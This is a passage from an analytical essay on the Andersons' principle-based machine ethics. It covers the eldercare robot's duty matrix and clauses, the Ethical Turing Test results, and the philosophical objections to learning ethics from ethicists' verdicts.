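2. It reduces all this to ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two concern the battery (whether it is low and whether it is full), and three concern medication (whether a dose is due, whether the robot has given a reminder and whether the patient has refused). The other five record whether the patient has been still for too long, whether the robot has engaged the patient, whether interaction is lacking, whether the robot has given a warning and whether the patient has ignored it.
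3. A decision tree converts the perceptions into the action matrix, a table of the six actions and their current duty values.
4. The program sorts the actions by the principle and takes the first.
5. Berenz's software carries out the action through the Nao's own operating software.

The cycle runs about ten times a second, so a change in the room can quickly interrupt what the robot is doing. Michael Anderson gave the *Great Bend Tribune* a faster figure, "every hundredth of second."

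The Andersons reported no trials with older people in their 2010, 2015 or 2017 accounts, and their summary of the 2018 paper mentions only the simulated robot and the real one. Their demonstrations show that a robot can run on a learned principle, but not how residents would react to the robot or whether anyone would take more of their medicine.

### Why the robot reminds the patient

The 2017 slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, give an action matrix in which Remind comes first. A positive number always means that the action satisfies the duty, so in the harm row it means that the action reduces harm.

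| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for Remind, Charge and Seek task each add up to −1, so the three would tie if all duties counted equally, and the principle has to break the tie. Liao and colleagues reproduce the ten-clause principle from the 2018 paper. Each row below gives the lower bounds for one clause, and a lower bound of −4 again excludes nothing.

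| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
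| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Subtracting the scores for Charge and for Seek task from those for Remind gives:

- Remind over Charge: (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Remind over Seek task: (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0)

Reminding satisfies only clause 8 when compared with either charging or seeking a task. That clause requires an action to be at least one point better on commitments and allows it to be up to three points worse on readiness and two points worse on good. Reminding is two points worse than charging on readiness, which is within the limit, and two points worse than seeking a task on good, which is exactly the limit.

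Neither Charge nor Seek task beats Remind, because both are two points worse on commitments and every clause has a commitments bound of −1 or higher. Remind also beats Engage, Warn and Notify under clause 8. The full order is Remind, Seek task, Charge, Engage, Warn, Notify, with no ties.

The principle works well here, but it has odd consequences in other cases. (The next two examples are not the Andersons'.) Clause 1 sets no limit on harm. Suppose a patient has not moved for a long time, and Engage scores 1 on immobility while Notify scores −1. Suppose also that notifying someone would prevent serious harm, so Notify scores 2 on harm and Engage scores −2. If the other scores are equal, the principle strictly prefers Engage. The danger that a motionless patient may have collapsed ought to be counted in Engage's harm score rather than used to defend this preference.

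The principle also leaves some pairs of actions unranked. Suppose one medicine becomes due just after the patient has ignored a warning about another. If Remind scores two points better on commitments, Notify scores two points better on harm, and they score equally on immobility, no clause makes either action preferable. Most people would want the robot to notify someone first. The decision tree may never produce these scores, and an ethicist could correct the principle by entering the missing cases. Until then, the robot's choice in such cases would depend on how the programmer wrote the sorting routine.

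### Where the duty values come from

The decision tree that produces the scores is built in a separate step from learning the principle, using examples in which the project's ethicist supplied the action matrix for a given set of perceptions. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, though many could never occur, and each combination needs 6 × 7 = 42 scores. The tree extends the ethicist's examples to the remaining combinations.

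A consensus of ethicists supports the principle, but the scores in a given situation depend on one ethicist's examples, and the robot's choice depends heavily on those scores. This weakens the claim that the consensus guides the robot. Liao and colleagues describe a situation in which a fully charged robot has reminded a patient, who then refused the medication. Warn and Notify now each score 1 on harm, and the other four actions score −1, so Warn ranks above those four under clause 7. Warn also ranks above Notify, because the two differ only on autonomy, where Warn scores −1 and Notify −2.

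With these scores, the robot would never notify anyone. It can move from warning to notifying only if the tree changes the scores after the patient ignores the warning. The principle stays the same, so the order in which the robot reminds, warns and notifies depends on the tree.

Liao and colleagues also give a matrix for a low battery, in which Charge rises to 2 on readiness, Remind and Engage fall to −2, and Seek task stays at −1. Charge is therefore three points better than Seek task on readiness and two points worse on good. This satisfies clause 9, but the reverse comparison satisfies clause 4, so the two actions are equal under the principle. Liao and colleagues nevertheless rank Seek task ahead, as they do for the charged robot. If Seek task also fell to −2, Charge would rank above it. Warn comes first in this situation anyway, but when there is nothing to warn about, that one value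 could determine whether a robot with a low battery goes to its charger.

The newer design also seems to have lost the 2010 robot's ability to distinguish between patients by how dangerous a missed dose would be. None of the ten perceptions records this danger, and the tree uses only the perceptions, so a patient who refuses heart medicine and a patient who refuses a vitamin get the same matrix if everything else is equal. Liao and colleagues point out that designers can add perceptions, and the danger of a missed dose should be among the first they add.

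The robot's perceptions can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher note that case studies for ethical reasoning programs, including GenEth's, either interpret evidence very simply or receive the information ready-made. Liao and colleagues consider a case in which the robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged. They add a perception that the battery is abnormal and a rule that a "fully charged" reading overrides a "low battery" reading only if the battery is normal. Because the battery is abnormal, the robot accepts that it is low. This method catches contradictory readings but not a single false one, such as a mumbled "yes" that the robot hears as a refusal.

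### Justifying a choice

A CPB system is supposed to justify its actions in two stages, by citing a clause of its principle and then the training cases behind that clause. Anderson and Anderson describe the second stage as an argument by analogy with cases that ethicists have already settled. To justify choosing Remind over Charge, the system would first cite clause 8, which applies because reminding keeps a commitment that charging would break, and the loss of readiness is small enough to accept. It would then cite a training case in which ethicists judged that a similar commitment took priority.

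Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, write that the existing version of the robot could not explain why it took an action. They supply the first stage of an explanation by treating the choice as a debate. Each action that satisfies at least one duty is a candidate, and a candidate defeats any other that it outranks under some clause. After the refusal, Warn defeats Charge under clause 7, and the explanation is that reducing harm matters more here than readiness, even with some loss of autonomy. Liao and colleagues left linking clauses to training cases for future work.

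Even with both stages in place, the explanation would not cover how the robot arrived at the scores. A patient who asks why the robot threatened to call her doctor would learn that preventing harm outranked her autonomy. She might reasonably also want to know why the robot treated her as being in danger, and that answer is in the decision tree.

### Other eldercare robots

*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) presents a medication helper for people with dementia that runs on Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. It starts with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if needed, and finally leads the person to the medicine with step-by-step instructions. A large language model helps run the interaction. Both robots start gently to protect autonomy, but Pepper escalates by giving more help and the Nao by applying more pressure. Pepper's approach is clearly better for someone who has forgotten where the pills are.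 It does not settle what to do about a person who understands and still refuses, which is the problem the Andersons began with.

Another approach draws on virtue ethics and gives the robot a character that its operators can adjust to local ethical expectations, which differ between communities. Researchers have tried this in a simulated eldercare robot. The Andersons would need new cases, and possibly a new principle, to make the same adjustment.

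ElliQ, a commercial companion robot, relies partly on fixed limits. It can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but it can't access financial data, even if the user asks. CPB was meant to improve on this kind of veto, but a veto is probably the right design for financial data. The Andersons' robot has a similar limit without an explicit rule, because it can only choose among six actions and none of them involves financial data.

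## The Ethical Turing Test and the main objections

The Andersons checked GenEth's principles by giving ethicists the same dilemmas as the program and counting how often the answers matched. They called this the Ethical Turing Test in 2014. A machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but the Andersons set no pass mark.

The idea comes from *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Allen and his coauthors considered limiting the conversation to morality, or having a judge compare a person's actions with a machine's and pick out the less moral ones. The Andersons' version measures the machine's agreement with experts, without a judge or any imitation.

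### The results

The test had 28 questions covering all four kinds of dilemma to which the Andersons had applied GenEth. Seventeen were training cases and eleven were new. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases and two new ones: the driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, and a driver who brakes for a hay bale with no vehicle close behind.

Five ethicists answered, one of whom was the project's own.

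| Ethicist | Answers matching the program's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Outside ethicist A | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist B | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Outside ethicist C | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Outside ethicist D | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outside ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

The figure in the last row is not in the Andersons' paper, but it is fairer because the project's own ethicist helped produce the principles. Guessing between two actions would match about half the time, so 85% is a good result.

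Anderson and Anderson emphasize that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on all 28 questions, and they call this a consensus. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, so the 17 mismatched answers fell on the other 11. No question had more than two dissenters, so six questions had two and five had one. The project's own ethicist agreed with the program on all six questions that had two dissenters. The four outside ethicists therefore split evenly on those six and did not reach a consensus.

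No other principle could have scored higher, because the program always sided with the majority of ethicists. The missing 12% reflects disagreement among the ethicists. Anderson and Anderson hoped to raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer, but this could work only if it led more of the ethicists to agree with one another.

The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson play this down because a machine is less likely to work alone in such a sensitive area. Yet in Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Susan Anderson explains that they began with this dilemma because "the ethics is clear." The ethicists' disagreement suggests that it is less clear than she thought.

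### What the test leaves out

The principle already fits all its training cases, so only the eleven new questions test whether it generalizes. The ethicists judged short written descriptions. They did not check the duty values, or rank a longer list of actions as the eldercare robot must. The 2014 questions came before the robot's seven-duty principle, and they did not test the robot's sensors or the decision tree that fills in its action matrix.

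In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject this way of evaluating machines. They argue that a test based on imitation rewards deception, lets poor reasoning pass, and can hold a machine to a lower standard than it could reach. They prefer verification, in which designers make the machine's decision process transparent and show in advance that the machine will behave reliably.

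The complaint about deception hardly applies to the Andersons' program, which does not converse and has a principle anyone can read. The complaint about reasoning does apply, because the driving principle treats a small gain in lane-keeping as equal to preventing harm, and eight driving questions did not expose the mistake. A computer could find such mistakes by checking every possible comparison, and the Andersons' clauses are simple enough that this would be easy. CPB is better suited to Arnold and Scheutz's standard than to the Ethical Turing Test the Andersons chose.

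### Are ethicists' intuitions reliable?

If the verdicts a principle is learned from are bad, the principle will be bad too. Hooker and Kim point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They claim that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. They also find it inconsistent to build self-driving cars because people make mistakes and then base the cars' ethics on people's intuitions.

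In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson answers that ethics has experts, as any academic discipline does. He thinks people overlook this because everyone makes ethical decisions daily, but that most people are partial and inconsistent in those decisions and consider too few factors.

Hooker and Kim's evidence about professional ethicists is weaker than it appears. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and does not directly study their intuitions. Ethicists can be right about what to do and still not do it, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. But the appeal to expertise is also incomplete, because a consistent and impartial expert can still be wrong, and ethics has no independent measurement that would reveal the error.

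Disagreement among ethicists is the more serious problem. Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons' system offers no guidance when ethicists disagree, and that a machine may have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, especially about how machines should treat people. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether the dispute is about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much weight they deserve. If the dispute remains, the Andersons would not let a machine decide. They repeated this position in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint article by eight writers on machine ethics. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan similarly argue that machine ethics does not need universal agreement, since all plausible theories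 condemn killing for fun and bioethicists broadly agree on their principles.

The Andersons' rule is sensible for deciding which machines to build, but much less useful to a robot already in someone's home. If a patient refuses a pill and ethicists disagree about whether to call the doctor, the robot can't avoid the dispute by leaving the decision to a human, because calling one is the disputed action. The rule would also exclude more than the Andersons expect if they applied it strictly, because the outside ethicists split evenly on six questions.

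Hooker and Kim propose replacing intuitions with a test in the tradition of Kant. A person who acts for a reason must be able to believe, rationally, that the reason would still hold if everyone who had it acted the same way. A shopper who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails the test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach a meeting with his boss seems to pass, because few drivers are in that position. Hooker and Kim therefore require him to state his reason as generally as he actually holds it, which is that he needs to be on time. Ethicists then don't have to give a verdict on the case, but someone still has to judge what the driver's real reason is and what would happen if everyone acted on it.

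### Public opinion and the meaning of care

In 2020, the Andersons, Edmond Awad and Beishui Liao proposed combining ethical principles with public opinion. Susan Anderson says in the interview that she had opposed letting machines act alone where lives are at stake, but discussions with Awad changed her mind about driverless cars. She now thinks they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that people might accept them if the majority in each society decided what the cars should do when someone may die.

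This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it does not make the resulting verdicts more reliable. Susan Anderson thinks that emotion often drives ordinary people's views on life-and-death decisions. She also says the proposal is consistent with her earlier view that only humans should make such decisions, because humans give the cars their rules. By that standard, her earlier view excludes almost nothing, since it allows any machine that follows rules given by humans.

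People who agree on a principle can also disagree about what its terms mean. For the Delft thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers during work on a robot that moves among people. Both groups valued responsiveness, but the nurses meant that a patient felt heard, while the engineers meant that the robot gave a signal such as a light or a click. In a later comparison with 20 participants, people judged the same movements safe in a hospital but rude in a care home.

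This was a small case study at one company, and it did not involve ethicists, so it does not refute the Andersons' claim about consensus. But it suggests that their method is vulnerable to disagreement about scores. Ethicists might all agree that respect for autonomy outweighs a small benefit and still disagree about whether a third reminder scores −1 or −2 on autonomy, and the robot needs that score before it can apply the principle.

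### Could a large benefit outweigh one person's rights?

Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for a fraud she did not commit. This satisfies the media and raises the share price, which benefits 10,000 people. They argue that the Andersons' system could avoid endorsing the lie only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. If only one stockholder benefited, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people benefit.

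The objection assumes that the program adds the duties together. W.D. added them, as other weighted systems do, but a principle made of clauses does not. Suppose that lying scores 10,000 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy, and that refusing to lie scores 0 and 2. These scores leave out the harm of prison, which would only strengthen the case against lying. The differentials for lying are then 10,000 for beneficence and −4 for autonomy. Every clause of the MedEthEx principle requires an autonomy differential of at least −2, so lying satisfies none of them, no matter how many stockholders there are.

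Refusing to lie has an autonomy differential of 4, and MedEthEx's first clause requires only 3. That clause originally set no limit on lost benefit. If it still sets none when the beneficence scale grows, refusing is preferable without any change to the autonomy score.

So Hooker and Kim are wrong about clauses in general, but part of their objection is right, because the protection depends on which bounds the program learned. Under the eldercare robot's ten-clause principle, lying still satisfies no clause if the two actions are equal on the other five duties. But refusing doesn't satisfy one either, because the only clause that a gain in autonomy alone can satisfy allows a loss of at most one point on good. The principle therefore doesn't rank the two actions. When duties are closely tied, Michael Anderson would have the machine choose either action once time runs out, which here would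 leave the manager's freedom to chance.

Effects on different people can also be added together before the program applies any clause, because each duty's score reflects the number of people affected. Suppose the lie would save 10,000 stockholders from small losses. In the harm score, those losses could together outweigh the harm of prison, and the robot's seventh clause would then favor lying, whatever the effect on the manager's autonomy. The same problem could arise for a care robot if keeping one resident in her room would spare thirty others some annoyance. This is the best version of Hooker and Kim's objection, and writing the principle as clauses does not resolve it.

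They are also right that a number does not explain what violates autonomy. On their account, an action violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with their plan, and plans have conditions. Suppose a man intends to cross the street once no cars are coming. Pulling him back from an empty street interferes with his plan, but pulling him out of the path of a car he has not noticed does not. The same distinction would help an eldercare robot. A patient who skips a pill because she thinks she has already taken it probably plans to take each dose once, so correcting her does not interfere with her plan.

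### What if the duties leave something out?

Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, who interviewed the Andersons in 2021, raise what they call the moral frame problem. A machine with a finite set of principles may fail to recognize that a situation calls for ethical judgment.

Susan Anderson answers that machines will work in narrow domains for the foreseeable future, each with a limited number of relevant features. She also argues that a machine never has to decide whether a situation is ethically significant, because it applies the principle to every action it takes, however trivial. Michael Anderson adds that people have finite capacities too, and that the number of relevant features is probably not infinite.

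Putting every action through the principle removes the need to recognize ethical situations, but it doesn't help when no duty covers an ethically relevant feature. None of the eldercare robot's seven duties concerns privacy, so if a resident has been sitting still in the bath, the robot will score approaching her exactly as it would in the living room. GenEth can add a duty when an ethicist enters conflicting cases, but the robot can't add one itself while it is working.

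The Andersons claimed in 2019 that a learned principle can ideally ensure ethical behavior even in unanticipated situations, and that they had observed this in their projects. The claim is plausible for situations that combine familiar features in new ways, but not for situations with new features.

Another example also shows how much a designer must foresee. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins ask whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine. In an article by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons reply that respecting the patient's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and that a doctor might have instructed the robot to contact her if the patient drank heavily. That instruction settles the case only because the doctor anticipated the drinking. The philosopher Erica Neely, who contributed to the same article, notes that the effect on the patient's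 health would probably not matter if he were in palliative care, so the robot would need that information too.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins used the wine example in a broader critique, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For instance, the Corti system listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, but a person decides what to do. If the aim is to prevent harm, they think engineers should build safe robots and call them safe robots.

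The Andersons reply that companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, so machine ethics is necessary even if some decisions should stay with people. They also argue that ethics involves more than safety. For example, a robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him from running in front of a car. Another worry is that people will believe a moral machine cares about them. The Andersons agree that deceiving vulnerable people in this way is wrong. They think a robot should recognize feelings without having any, and that its designers and builders are to blame if it misbehaves.

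Fabio Fossa, another contributor, gives a better example of the difference between safety and ethics. If a patient of sound mind decides to stop eating and her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her, the robot is safe but may be wronging her.

The Andersons therefore have a good answer to the proposal to talk only about safe robots, but a weaker one to a point Alejandro Rosas makes in the same article. Rosas supports research on moral machines, though he thinks a robot in a limited domain can behave well by following rules like "if the facts are these, do this," while its programmers do the ethical reasoning. The eldercare robot fits his description. Its choice depends only on its ten perceptions, so a table with one action for each combination of perceptions could produce the same behavior without any principle. The principle adds a reason for each choice and a way to extend the ethicists'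 verdicts to new combinations. Both are worth having, but the case for CPB then depends heavily on explanations that the robot could not yet give in 2018.

An explicit principle also creates the risk that a small change could make a robot harmful. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and coauthor, reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. The eldercare robot's principle is a table of 70 numbers. Changing the harm bound in its seventh clause from 1 to −4 would remove that clause's limit on harm.

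Formosa and Ryan suggest replacing the general dispute with questions about which machines to build, where to use them and for what purpose. That seems right. A robot that reminds people to take their pills and calls a nurse needs much less justification than one that decides whom to rescue.

### Language models

In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson argued that deep learning had little to offer machine ethics, because it needs a lot of data and very little data on ethics exists. The Andersons also doubted that anyone could guarantee the behavior of systems that learn from unvetted data and whose reasoning can't be inspected.

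The argument about data is weaker now, because language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text and do not need thousands of cases that ethicists have judged. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults compared moral evaluations by people with those of GPT-4, now several generations old. Without knowing which were which, they rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist.

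Both studies measured what the public thinks of moral advice. By the Andersons' standard, it matters more whether ethicists would reach the same verdicts. Their concern about guarantees also remains, because a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, whereas a clause is the rule the program used.

Giving the Andersons' 28 questions to a language model would be easy, but the test could not show that the model was better than the learned principles, because they already have the highest score that the five ethicists' answers allow.
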